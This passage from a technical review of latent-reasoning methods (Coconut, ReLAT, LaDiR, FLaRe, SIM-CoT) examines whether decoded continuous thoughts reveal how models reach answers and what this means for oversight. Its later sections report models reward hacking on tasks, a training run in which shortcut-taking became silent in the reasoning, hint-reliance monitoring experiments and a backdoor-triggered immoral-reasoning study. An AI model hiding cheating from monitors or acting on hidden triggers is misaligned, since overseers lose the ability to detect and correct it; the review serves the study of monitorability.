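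Jin and colleagues tested a simpler version of output-head supervision on Coconut. They trained GPT-2 on ProsQA so that the output head, applied to each thought, predicts the first token of the category reached in the step that the thought replaces. If Tom is a terpus and every terpus is a brimpus, the target would be the first token of "brimpus". In 17% of cases the target is ambiguous because another category in the puzzle starts with the same token.

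On their edited puzzles, this raised counterfactual responsiveness from 10.1% to 29.6%, and accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 89.6% to 95.6%. This is the best evidence so far that supervising thoughts through the output head makes a model attend to the facts it should reason from. The model still responds to the edits far less often than a model that writes out its reasoning.

But the edits changed the question rather than the thoughts. In the ordinary Coconut model, swapping thoughts between the original and edited puzzles changed only 2 of 2,430 answers. Jin and colleagues don't report this test for the supervised model, so its better responses may not depend on the thoughts. They also didn't try a separate decoder, which would have shown whether the choice of head matters.

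### Recovering the question instead of the steps

*Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* introduces ReLAT, which instead reconstructs the original question from the thoughts. The idea is that if the question can't be recovered from a thought, the thought has lost part of what the problem specifies. Reconstruction needs no reference steps, so ReLAT can run on each new question as it arrives.

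For every question, the model produces 16 thoughts. Each is an average of the vocabulary's token vectors, weighted by the output head's probabilities. The same model then tries to write out the question from the thoughts alone. If $q_1, \dots, q_m$ are the question's tokens and $z_{1:16}$ the thoughts, the loss is

$$L_{\text{rec}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{m} \log p\big(q_k \mid z_{1:16},\, q_{<k}\big).$$

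The model trains a small set of temporary weights on this loss for 16 steps. It then answers the question and discards those weights.

ReLAT raised the average accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on five benchmarks from 50.9% to 67.1%. A method that passes thoughts along without checking them reached 61.1%. The most useful control trains the model to predict the question without going through the thoughts. It scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, where ReLAT scored 63.3%, and 40.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where ReLAT scored 48.0%. Routing the reconstruction through the thoughts therefore seems to help, although the AIME gap is only four of 30 problems. ReLAT takes nearly three times as long per question as the unmodified model.

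However, in the final step the model answers using only the question and the adjusted weights, without the thoughts it has just improved. The thoughts can affect the answer only through those weights, so the gains are not evidence that the answer uses their content. The paper also doesn't report how accurately the model recovered the questions, or whether poor recovery predicts wrong answers.

Recovering the question from a thought would be a doubtful test of reasoning in any case, because a thought that copied the question would pass without containing any reasoning. On the problem about Walt's 41 miles, a thought that holds only the 28 miles walked so far would fail, even though the model needs nothing else when it can still attend to the 41 in the question.

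## FLaRe: comparing what a thought says with what the answer does

SIM-CoT, SELR, CoLT and LOTUS train the thoughts and the means of reading them in the same run. LaDiR and FLaRe instead first train an autoencoder to learn a space of vectors that a decoder can turn back into written reasoning, then train a second model to generate points in that space for new questions. FLaRe also combines two measurements that earlier work had mostly made separately. It gives the model a thought from a slightly different question, then checks what the thought decodes to and whether the answer changes to match.

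### Building the space first

*LaDiR* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains an autoencoder on written solutions, one sentence at a time. The encoder compresses each sentence into a block of a few vectors, and the decoder, a language model with frozen weights, has to reconstruct the sentence from that block. A second language model then learns to generate such blocks one after another and to write the answer from the question and the finished blocks.

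FLaRe (flow-based latent reasoning) follows the same plan but compresses the whole solution into one code of eight 512-number vectors. It uses separate objectives for reconstruction, generation and answering. Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos present it in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*.

For reconstruction, the encoder reads a solution written as equations, $r$, and returns a mean and a spread for every number in the code. Training draws a code $z$ at random from that distribution. The decoder then has to write the equations from the code alone, and the same solution in sentences, $r'$, from the code and the question $q$:

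$$L_{\text{rec}} = -\log p_{\text{dec}}(r \mid z) - \log p_{\text{dec}}(r' \mid z, q) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}.$$

The $D_{\text{KL}}$ term measures how far the encoder's distribution is from standard random noise, and its weight $\beta$ is only 0.00001. The other two terms are decoding losses much like SIM-CoT's. But the encoder takes the finished solution as input, so a low loss shows only that the code can store that solution.

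From then on, the autoencoder's weights stay fixed. The mean code of each training solution, rescaled to a standard range, becomes the target $\bar z$ for the reasoning model, a one-billion-parameter Llama that sees only the question. The Llama learns to reach the target by flow matching. *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) explains this technique as learning how a sample should move, at each position and time, so that random noise gradually turns into data. Training mixes the target with noise $\epsilon$, and the model predicts the velocity that leads from one to the other:

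$$z_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,\bar z, \qquad L_{\text{flow}} = \lVert v_\theta(z_t, t, q) - (\bar z - \epsilon)\rVert^2 .$$

$t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished code), and $v_\theta$ is the model's prediction. For example, if a single number has a noise value of −1 and a target of 3, then at $t = 0.25$ the mixture is 0 and the correct velocity is 4. Moving at that velocity for the remaining 0.75 units of time takes the number from 0 to 3. For a new question, the model starts from noise and normally takes 20 short steps, predicting the velocity again at each one.

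It needs several steps because different codes may suit the same question. A model trained on squared error learns the average of the velocities that fit its current position. If the target is equally likely to be 3 or 5, the first prediction from pure noise points to 4, which may not belong to any solution. As the noise fades, later predictions can settle on 3 or 5.

The same Llama also writes the answer $a$, with the loss

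$$L_{\text{ans}} = -\log p_\theta(a \mid q, \tilde z).$$

Half the time, $\tilde z$ is the target code with a little noise mixed in. The other half, it is the model's own one-step estimate of the code, which teaches the model to use imperfect thoughts. The total loss is $5L_{\text{flow}} + L_{\text{ans}}$. Here $\tilde z$ is a constant in the answer loss, so no gradient flows through a thought to make it more useful.

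Neither of the reasoning model's losses involves the decoder. Its thoughts become readable because they imitate codes that the decoder can already read.

### Two readings of one thought

Ouali and colleagues score each thought in two ways. In the direct reading, the reasoning model answers from the question and the thought, as in normal use. In the decoded reading, the frozen decoder writes the thought out as equations without seeing the question, and the last number counts as the answer. After the training described so far (stage 1), the direct reading was right on 55.3% of GSM8K problems and the decoded reading on 61.3%. Self-training in stage 2 raised these figures to 59.1% and 62.6%.

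The decoded text is right more often than the model's own answer. In stage 1, the decoded solution must have ended in the right number while the model's answer was wrong on at least 6% of the problems. Ouali and colleagues attribute the gap to small differences between generated thoughts and the encoder's clean codes. The decoder writes one token at a time and can turn a slightly wrong vector into well-formed equations, but the direct reading has no such correction. With three billion parameters, the decoder may also do some of the arithmetic itself.

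Partly denoised thoughts in LaDiR suggest how a decoder behaves on imperfect vectors. In one puzzle, the goal is to make 81 from 43, 9, 54 and 25. When the thought block was still 80% noise, it decoded to 43+8 = 51, 54−24 = 30 and 51+30 = 81. The arithmetic is correct, but 8 and 24 are not in the puzzle. A little later the text included the false equation 54−25 = 28, and the finished block decoded to a correct solution. Kang and colleagues describe this as the model correcting its reasoning. The decoder could also be producing the most plausible equations it can from a vector that is gradually becoming less noisy.

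In FLaRe, the steps after the first make the decoded text more accurate but do little for the direct answer. After one step in stage 1, 40.6% of thoughts decoded to the right answer, while direct accuracy was 55.3%. The other 19 steps raised decoded accuracy by 20.7 points and left direct accuracy unchanged. After stage 2, going from one step to twenty raised decoded accuracy from 36.6% to 62.6% and direct accuracy from 56.7% to 59.1%. Ouali and colleagues explain that the model learned to answer from one-step estimates, so a rough thought is enough. With one step in stage 2, the model therefore answers at least a fifth of the problems correctly even though its thoughts decode to a wrong solution.

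FLaRe's speed claims and readability tests use different numbers of steps. With two steps, FLaRe reaches 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning in a quarter of the time, but the readability tests use twenty. With twenty steps, the model takes 461 milliseconds to answer, compared with 267 for written reasoning. The faster setting may be nearly as readable, since decoded accuracy in stage 1 reached 58.2% with two steps.

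The decoded text also varies more than the answers. Ouali and colleagues generated 16 thoughts per question from different random noise. In stage 1, the decoded solutions for a question ended in 3.41 different numbers on average, while the model gave 2.68 different answers. In stage 2, the averages were 2.89 and 1.93. Some changes to a thought evidently alter the text but not the answer, as one would expect if the model also relies on the question.

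### Why better reconstruction did not mean better reasoning

Developers can't reliably choose an autoencoder by how well it restores written solutions, because that hardly predicts how well a model will reason with its codes. Ouali and colleagues built 66 autoencoders, varying the size of the code, the training data, the decoder and other features, and trained a reasoning model on the codes of each. The correlation between exact reconstruction and the reasoning model's decoded accuracy was −0.12, which is too close to zero to suggest that better reconstruction harms reasoning.

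Larger codes allowed more solutions to be reconstructed but lowered the model's accuracy. Switching the encoder's input from sentences to equations raised both exact reconstruction, from 43.8% to 98.5%, and direct accuracy, from 40.9% to 48.6%. Equations leave out names and wording, so the same eight vectors can hold the whole solution and the model has less to generate.

Corrupting the encoder's input and the codes during training improved FLaRe's reasoning but made reconstruction somewhat less accurate. Training replaces 30% of the encoder's input tokens with random ones, adds noise to half the codes and blanks out parts of them, while the decoder still has to write the original solution. Without this corruption, the decoder restored 99.8% of solutions instead of 96.8%, but direct accuracy fell from 47.1% to 43.8%. The corruption forces neighboring codes to decode to the same solution,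 so the reasoning model only has to produce a code close to the right one. Otherwise, a slightly wrong code may keep the plan of the solution but change its numbers.

Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern in LaDiR. Reconstruction was nearly perfect with six vectors per sentence, and adding more vectors lowered accuracy on GSM8K. Training the autoencoder without noise in its codes cut accuracy from 84.2% to 68.3%.

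Research on image generation offers two explanations for this conflict. According to *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID* (2026), a decoder works best when the codes of different images lie far apart, but a point generated between them may then correspond to no sensible image. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) argues that the main problem is the kind of errors generation makes, rather than too much information in the code. These errors are of similar size in every direction, while a decoder is much more sensitive to errors in some directions than in others. If that holds for written solutions, a detailed code could work once training penalized the errors that most affect the decoder's output. *DiLaDiff* (2026), which generates ordinary text in a similar way, gives this some support, because a larger space improved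 reconstruction but became hard to model when the developers did not adjust its regularization. The experiments on FLaRe can't show which explanation is right because enlarging a code changes both its information and its geometry.

Reconstruction accuracy is also the wrong measure for anyone who wants to read a model's reasoning. With the final type of autoencoder, the decoder restored about 99% of unseen solutions exactly from the encoder's codes, but only 61.3% of the thoughts that the reasoning model generated in stage 1 decoded to a correct answer.

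### Ann's age and the twin test

Ouali and colleagues tested whether answers depend on thoughts by pairing GSM8K questions with "twins" that differ in one number. In their example, Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the question is how old he will be in 3 years. The solution is 9×2 = 18 and 18+3 = 21. In the twin, Ann is 8, so the solution is 8×2 = 16 and 16+3 = 19.

FLaRe runs the model on the twin, saves the resulting thought, and inserts it while the model answers the original question. An answer of 19 counts as following the inserted thought, 21 as following the original question, and anything else as neither. Both thoughts are generated from the same random noise, so the noise can't account for the difference. The twin's new number and final answer never appear in the original solution, which makes an accidental match less likely.

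This procedure gave 824 pairs. In many of them, the model can't solve the twin, so its thought doesn't lead to the twin's answer. Ouali and colleagues therefore also report results for "clean" pairs, where the model answers both questions correctly without a swap. The table gives percentages. PCCoT is a method related to CODI that refines all its thoughts together in three rounds.

| Model | Twin's answer, clean pairs | Twin's answer, all pairs | Neither answer, all pairs | Original answer, all pairs |
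|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 99.9 | 97.2 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| FLaRe, stage 1 | 91.4 | 39.7 | 51.6 | 8.7 |
| FLaRe, stage 2 | 76.1 | 37.3 | 47.7 | 15.0 |
| CODI | 68.4 | 31.8 | 48.4 | 19.8 |
| PCCoT | 62.3 | 27.7 | 51.6 | 20.8 |
| Coconut | 19.2 | 7.3 | 63.2 | 29.5 |

On clean pairs, FLaRe's stage 1 model follows the swapped thought nearly as reliably as a model follows written steps. Its rate over all pairs is low mostly because of bad thoughts. In 98% of the cases where the model gave neither answer, it also got the twin wrong when answering it normally.

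CODI reaches 68.4% with no decoding loss and no autoencoder, so a model can depend heavily on its thoughts even when they weren't trained to be readable. The gap between CODI and FLaRe's stage 2 model is only about eight points, and the comparison is imprecise because each model has its own set of clean pairs. Those sets are also fairly small, since the figures in the table imply at most about 360 clean pairs for stage 1 and 400 for stage 2.

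Following a thought is not the same as working through it. The reference equations end with the answer, so a good FLaRe thought for the twin contains 19 as well as 16. The model may take the 16 and add 3, or it may simply copy the 19, and the twin test counts both as following. (Shen and colleagues had removed the last equation from CODI's training text to prevent this kind of copying.)

FLaRe's encoder can turn any written solution into a code, so it could help distinguish copying from calculating. A researcher could encode the inconsistent solution 9×2 = 20 and 20+3 = 21, then give the model that code with the original question. An answer of 21 would suggest that the model copies the last number (or ignores the thought), while 23 would mean that it calculates from the 20. Training on damaged solutions may have taught the encoder to correct errors, so the researcher would first have to check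 that the code decodes to both false equations.

### Replacing the whole thought

Ouali and colleagues also replaced thoughts with less closely matched substitutes. The table shows direct accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

| Thought given to the model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 55.3 | 59.1 |
| The average thought | 47.4 | 47.3 |
| None | 40.6 | 39.3 |
| A thought from another question | 5.9 | 21.6 |

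The last row shows that a thought can strongly influence the answer. When a thought from another question replaces the original, the stage 1 model solves almost nothing, even though the right question is still visible. In Render-of-Thought, the same kind of swap had practically no effect.

Replacing each thought with the average thought, which contains nothing specific to the question, lowers the stage 1 model's accuracy by only 7.9 points. So although the model follows a thought when it has one, it can answer most of the problems it gets right without a thought specific to them. With no thought, it solves 40.6%, compared with 30.3% for a model trained only on questions and answers, so part of FLaRe's gain probably comes from better weights.

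These results help interpret the twin test. When the model solves Ann's problem normally, a good thought and the shortcut from the question both lead to 21. The swap makes them lead to different answers, so the model's answer shows which one it followed. In stage 1 it usually follows the thought, but this doesn't mean the model would have failed without it.

### Checking the text and the answer together

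The twin test does not use the decoder. Ouali and colleagues also run a joint test, in which they decode the inserted thought and check whether the text shows the twin's values and whether the answer matches the twin's. They use only pairs where the changed number alters an intermediate result, as in Ann's problem, where 18 becomes 16. Coconut, CODI and PCCoT have no decoder, so the test uses the output head's top token at each thought instead.

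The first three columns of figures below are the published percentages, and the last two follow by subtraction.

| Model | Text shows twin's values | Answer follows twin | Both | Text only | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe, stage 1 | 81.0 | 44.1 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 3.6 |
| FLaRe, stage 2 | 81.5 | 44.1 | 41.8 | 39.7 | 2.3 |
| CODI | 24.8 | 40.3 | 16.1 | 8.7 | 24.2 |
| PCCoT | 32.7 | 34.9 | 13.5 | 19.2 | 21.4 |
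| Coconut | 44.7 | 8.9 | 6.4 | 38.3 | 2.5 |

When FLaRe's stage 1 answer follows the twin, the decoded text contains the twin's values 92% of the time, compared with 40% for CODI. FLaRe's decoded text therefore seldom omits the content that changed the answer.

The reverse inference is much weaker. When FLaRe's text shows the twin's values, the answer follows them only half the time. In Coconut, it follows them one time in seven, which is close to what a parallel summary would produce.

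FLaRe's mismatches probably have a different cause. Ouali and colleagues found that in most of them the thought goes wrong after the value in question. For example, a thought for Ann's twin might decode to 8×2 = 16 and 16+3 = 18, and the model might answer 18. The test counts this as a mismatch because 18 isn't the twin's answer, even though the text and the model's answer agree. If the model answered 21 instead, the text would be misleading. Comparing the last number in the decoded text with the model's answer to the same question would separate these cases, but Ouali and colleagues don't report how often the two agree. The 40.5% for "both" is therefore a poor estimate of how often the text is faithful, and could be well below the true rate.

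CODI's many "answer only" cases are also hard to interpret. The answer may depend on content that isn't readable, or the top token may just be a poor way to read it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used the top ten tokens for this reason. A trained decoder with three billion parameters is a far stronger way to read a thought than a single top token, even though Ouali and colleagues made matching easier for the baselines. They accepted a baseline's value when its first token appeared, whereas FLaRe's decoder had to write the exact number.

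The same imbalance in reader quality affects a simpler readability test that involves no swap. FLaRe's decoded thoughts contained all the reference results in the right order 46.0% of the time in stage 1 and 48.6% in stage 2. CODI reached 38.5%, Coconut 19.1%, and a model without thoughts, read at six inserted pause positions, 3.8%. FLaRe's lead over CODI is modest given how much better its reader is. Some of FLaRe's misses are correct solutions that use different steps.

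Both tests swap the entire thought, so they can't rule out that it holds separate copies of a number, one used by the decoder and the other used to produce the answer. FLaRe makes this less likely, at least in stage 1, because it trains the encoder first and only on reconstruction. The target codes therefore contain what the decoder needs and are never adjusted to improve the answer. If the model answers using a thought that resembles these targets, it has to use content learned for reconstruction. In SIM-CoT, the answer loss and the decoding loss train the same vectors at the same time, so each loss can shape a different part of them. FLaRe's encoder could still store a number twice, and blanking out parts of the code even encourages some duplication, but it also encourages the decoder to use both copies.

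### How self-training changed the balance

Stage 2 removes part of this protection because its answer loss does reach the thoughts. It uses 100,000 new questions with answers but no written solutions. For each question, the model generates eight thoughts and the decoder writes them out. If a decoded solution ends in the right number, the encoder turns it back into a clean code, which becomes a new target for the flow loss. This check covers only the final number, so a solution with a wrong step can pass.

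At the same time, the model learns to answer from thoughts it has just generated:

$$L_{\text{roll}} = -\log p_\theta\big(a \mid q,\, G_\theta(q, \epsilon)\big).$$

$G_\theta(q,\epsilon)$ is the thought the model produces from noise $\epsilon$ in ten steps. Gradients flow back through all ten steps, so errors in the answer change how the model builds its thoughts.

This answer loss accounts for most of the improvement. Direct accuracy rose from 55.3% to 59.1% with the full method. It was 55.1% without the answer loss, 56.8% when the gradient stopped at the finished thought, and 57.1% when the model trained on decoded solutions whose answers had not been checked. Decoded accuracy rose by only 1.3 points with the full method, so self-training mainly helped the model turn its thoughts into answers.

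Yet the stage 2 model follows swapped thoughts less often. On clean pairs, the rate fell from 91.4% to 76.1%. When the model was given a thought from another question, its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 21.6%. Ouali and colleagues conclude that the model relies a little more on the question.

A likely reason is that $L_{\text{roll}}$ always trains the model to give the correct answer, even when the generated thought is wrong. Suppose the model's thought for Ann's original problem contains 16 instead of 18. To lower the loss, the model can improve the thought, or it can learn to detect the conflict with the question and answer 21 anyway. The second habit makes the model more accurate, but the twin test counts it as a failure to follow. Stage 1 also trained the model on imperfect thoughts, but half of that training used correct codes with a little noise, which the model could rely on.

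The replacement tests suggest that the shortcut did not get stronger. With the average thought, accuracy was nearly the same in both stages (47.4% and 47.3%), and without any thought it fell slightly. The accuracy gained by using the model's own thought instead of the average one grew from 7.9 to 11.8 points. So the stage 2 model benefits more from good thoughts and follows bad ones less. This is a mixed result for anyone who wants the decoded text to explain the answer, because the model overrides its thoughts more often and the text doesn't show when.

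### Beyond short arithmetic

All these tests used FLaRe with the one-billion-parameter Llama, one random starting point per question, and arithmetic problems whose solutions average 3.3 steps. The twins are simpler still, because the changed number must appear only once in the question and be used in only one step. For other model sizes, Ouali and colleagues report accuracy but not results from the twin or joint test. A three-billion-parameter FLaRe solved 65.2% of GSM8K, compared with 72.4% for written reasoning, but nobody has shown whether its answers follow its thoughts as well as the smaller model's do.

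The design may work less well for longer reasoning. Eight vectors easily encode solutions written as short equations, but when the same solutions are written as sentences, fewer than half can be restored exactly. Larger codes are harder to generate. Ouali and colleagues tried codes of 8, 12 or 16 vectors, depending on the length of the solution. This brought no gain on GSM8K, where eight vectors are already enough, and it has not been tested on problems that need more.

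LaDiR avoids a fixed size by adding a block for every sentence. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama, it averaged 43.5% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.3% for written reasoning, and the two were about equal on GSM8K (84.8% against 84.9%). But the evidence that its text explains its answers consists of examples. In one, Gretchen has 110 coins, with 30 more gold ones than silver ones. The second block decodes to a sentence that wrongly gives $x+30$ as the number of silver coins instead of gold ones. The later blocks continue as if $x+30$ were the number of gold coins, and the answer, 70, is correct. Either the decoder introduced the error, or the model made it and the answer was unaffected.

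On the number puzzles, Kang and colleagues switched off the separate answer and scored the decoded text instead. The text and the answer can't disagree in that setup, but the model must write out its thoughts to answer. On the mathematics benchmarks, where LaDiR answers separately with access to the question, Kang and colleagues did not swap or remove any thoughts. Ouali and colleagues retrained LaDiR to compare its accuracy with FLaRe's but left it out of the twin test.

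In *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows*, Tu, Fu and colleagues (2026) also train an autoencoder on written reasoning first, then teach a model to generate the autoencoder's codes from left to right. They apply the method to programming, where different thoughts for the same task can decode to different strategies and lead to different correct programs. The researchers still treat the decoded text "only as qualitative probes", not as a faithful explanation of how the model reasons.

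## What an overseer could learn from decoded thoughts

An overseer can catch a model that cheats on a task or deceives its user if the decoded text reveals the behavior often enough, even if the text isn't a faithful account of every answer. Written reasoning already reveals such behavior fairly well. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated monitor that reads a model's chain of thought and flags suspicious cases, so that the developer can block the response, replace it or look more closely. Models that exploit a flaw in a task often say so in their reasoning, with phrases like "Let's hack". OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* showed that reading o3-mini's reasoning could expose cheating on coding tasks far better than watching its actions and outputs alone, even when the weaker GPT-4o did the reading.

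### What a decoder could restore

Written reasoning is informative partly because models need it. A transformer passes information upward through its layers, and a result from a late layer can return to the first layer only as a written token. Korbak and colleagues point out that a long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text. Models also tend to reason in words even when they don't have to. A continuous thought removes the need for text, because the vector carries the result back to the first layer. Korbak and colleagues warn that latent reasoning models might not have to put any of their thoughts into words.

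Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, drew on interviews with 25 experts for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They call written reasoning the most informative signal monitors currently have, and they think methods that examine a model's internal vectors are too immature to make up for its loss. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will take over. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that monitoring relies on are weakening, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

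Commercial models have taken a small step toward latent reasoning. According to the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's Astra uses a little recurrent depth, meaning it reuses layers to think longer before writing, much as LOTUS does. OpenAI believes this has done minimal damage to monitoring so far.

If models that reason in continuous thoughts spread, a supervised decoder could translate those thoughts into text that existing monitors can read. SIM-CoT's decoder is not used to produce answers, so a developer could run it only on the responses that matter most, without slowing the model down. In FLaRe's joint test, when a swapped thought changed the answer as expected, the decoded text usually contained the values responsible for the change.

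The decoder also doesn't have to be perfect to match written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that planted an answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only about 39%. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning until interpretability methods offer similar insight. There are several reasons to doubt that a decoding loss provides that insight.

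### The loss rewards the expected step

The decoding loss measures only how well a thought decodes to its reference step, regardless of what the model computed. Suppose a coding model has to repair a function that fails a test, and the reference step is "correct the loop so that it includes the last item". The model instead writes code that returns whatever value the test checks for. If its thought decodes to an accurate description of this trick, the decoder might give the reference step a probability of 0.05, for a loss of about 3.0. If the thought decodes to the reference step with a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, so training favors the inaccurate text. (Both probabilities are invented.)

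The model could also lower the loss by repairing the loop, which would be a real improvement. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that direct supervision of reasoning might make models reason more safely. But the loss is just as low if the thought carries the reference step as a parallel summary.

Korbak and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final result, so it shapes a model's written reasoning only through the reasoning's contribution to that result. The reasoning can therefore contain things that training discourages in the output, such as an intention to misbehave, which is much of why it is useful to a monitor. An auxiliary decoding loss removes this advantage because it makes the text itself a training target.

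A Google training run shows what can happen when training acts on the text of a model's reasoning, though it is only an analogy because it involved neither continuous thoughts nor a decoder. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took silently grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant.

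The penalty made the text look better while the behavior got worse. However, Google's penalty targeted admissions of cheating, whereas a decoding loss rewards one particular step and treats an admission like any other wrong text. The run was also small and not part of any production model. The result makes the risk for decoded thoughts more plausible but doesn't show how large that risk is.

### A monitor that reads SIM-CoT's decoder

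Ferreira and colleagues ran the closest existing test of decoded text as a monitoring signal. They added a hint, such as "I think the answer is 1020", to each math problem and counted the model as relying on the hint if its answer changed to the suggested one. The hints were always correct. The released SIM-CoT model did not exploit them, and its accuracy fell from 56.1% without hints to 29.5% with them. They therefore fine-tuned the model until it got 93.4% of the problems right with a hint and 54.5% without one.

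They then trained monitors to detect from a single run whether the model had relied on the hint. The table gives each monitor's AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random case of reliance higher than a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The SVAMP figures are published averages, and the GSM8K figures are calculated from those averages and the reported differences between the two tests.

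| What the monitor of SIM-CoT uses | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer matches the hint | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| The model's visible output (only an answer) | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| The decoder's text | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Tokens read through the output head | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Internal vectors at the answer | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The decoder's text barely helped the monitor on GSM8K and was slightly less useful than the visible output on SVAMP. The output head, which needs no decoding loss, helped more. A monitor that read a model's written reasoning reached 0.92 and 0.89. In that written reasoning, the final answer contradicted the last calculation in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and only 4% of the others, so the monitor could often detect the hint's influence from the text even when the text didn't mention it. Written reasoning gave no such advantage on everyday-knowledge questions,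 where many explanations can support the same answer.

This evidence comes from one model with a billion parameters, which learned to rely on hints through fine-tuning. The monitors also had labeled examples of the exact behavior they were meant to detect. An overseer would seldom have such examples for misconduct that nobody has foreseen, which limits classifiers of internal vectors in particular. Text has an advantage because a reader may recognize a bad plan without having seen one like it. But SIM-CoT's decoder learned to write reference equations and saw no sentences like "the user suggested 1020, so I'll say that". Of the four conditions that Barez and colleagues set for a faithful explanation, completeness is the hardest for such a decoder to meet, because the text would have to include every important cause of the answer.

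Decoded text is therefore more useful for raising suspicion than for removing it. Suppose, hypothetically, that one response in 100 involves cheating, and the decoder produces suspicious text for 10% of the cheating responses and 1% of the honest ones. Suspicious text then raises the probability of cheating from 1% to about 9%, enough to justify a closer look. Harmless text lowers the probability from 1% to only about 0.9%. Harmless text will be weak evidence whenever training pushes the decoder toward harmless text regardless of what the model does.

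### Reasoning without reference steps

A decoding loss also needs reference text as a target. Reference steps are plentiful for school arithmetic, but GPT-4 wrote the ones in GSM8K-Aug, so even here SIM-CoT's decoder learns to describe another model's solutions. That does little harm when there are only a few sensible ways to solve a problem. It matters much more when a model discovers its own methods through reinforcement learning, where the training signal depends on whether the result is right and there are no written steps to use as a reference.

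Korbak and colleagues worry that even written reasoning may drift away from readable English as developers scale up this kind of training. They argue that models currently use written reasoning much as people use language because they learned to do so in their initial training on text. Continuous thoughts have no such default meaning. If a developer stops applying the decoding loss when the reference steps run out, the answer reward can change the thoughts while the decoder keeps translating them as before.

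A second model could write the missing steps. But the decoder would then learn how the second model would have solved the problem, so its text would be least accurate when the latent model does something unexpected, which is the case an overseer cares about most. FLaRe's self-training uses its own decoded text instead of outside solutions, but this works only for tasks whose answers a developer can check.

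Dilgren and Wiegreffe's forward chaining is more promising in this respect, because it tests a proposed step by editing the question and needs no reference solution. But it depends on knowing exactly how a number should change, and it is hard to say what the equivalent edit would be for a thought about whether to follow an instruction.

Deceptive reasoning is also hard to supervise, because to label a thought with the step "give the user a false reason", a developer would have to know that the model was being deceptive at that moment. Developers can create such examples artificially, but it is an open question whether a decoder trained on them would recognize deception that a model developed on its own.

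### Small models with nothing to hide

The main experiments on decoding losses used models with at most about eight billion parameters, mostly on arithmetic or questions about images. The models had no incentive to conceal anything, and their errors and shortcuts were by-products of training. The tests therefore measure how often decoded text is wrong by accident.

Model size matters because a stronger model can do more without its thoughts. AISI measured how hard a math problem models can solve without writing out any steps. According to the Chinese news summary *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems that would take about six. OpenAI's study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some architecture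 changes improve this ability, and concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

A one-billion-parameter Llama can't solve many grade-school problems without its thoughts, so the decoded steps may describe computation that the answer depends on. A frontier model could presumably solve the same problems directly from the question. Tests of a large latent reasoning model would therefore have to use much harder tasks that it can't solve without its thoughts, and reference steps are scarcer for those tasks.

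No published study appears to have applied an auxiliary decoding loss to a continuous-thought model with a hidden objective. Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) came close in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, but they studied ordinary transformers and used a step-prediction loss only to aid training, not to read the model.

In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) studied continuous thoughts trained without a decoding loss. Ramjee used Coconut's method to train GPT-2 on 10,000 social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. One trigger in the prompt called for immoral reasoning, but the model usually still described a moral action unless a second trigger was also present. With the first trigger alone, 91.7% of its outputs were moral, compared with 94.2% with no trigger. With both triggers, 87.6% were immoral.

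A simple classifier could still tell from the thoughts whether the first trigger was active. Ramjee trained it on prompts that all contained the second trigger, then tested it on prompts without that trigger, where the outputs looked almost the same. It was right 89.4% of the time from the first thought, but only 58.3% of the time from the sixth. Ramjee concludes that monitors should concentrate on early thoughts. But in both training and testing, the two groups of prompts differed only in the first trigger, so the classifier may have detected a trace of the trigger itself rather than immoral reasoning. Its better performance on early thoughts fits either explanation.

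Ramjee's data would suit the missing experiment. A researcher could add SIM-CoT's decoder and train it only on the moral reasoning, then activate the first trigger and have a monitor read the decoded text. If the decoder were also trained on the immoral reasoning, detecting that reasoning would show little, because training would have taught the decoder to produce the text the monitor was looking for. Without those examples, the decoded text might become garbled, which could serve as a warning. It might also still read as fluent moral reasoning, and a monitor that read only this text would miss the change. To rule out a reaction to the trigger alone, the researcher would need a control model trained with the same trigger but no change in its reasoning.
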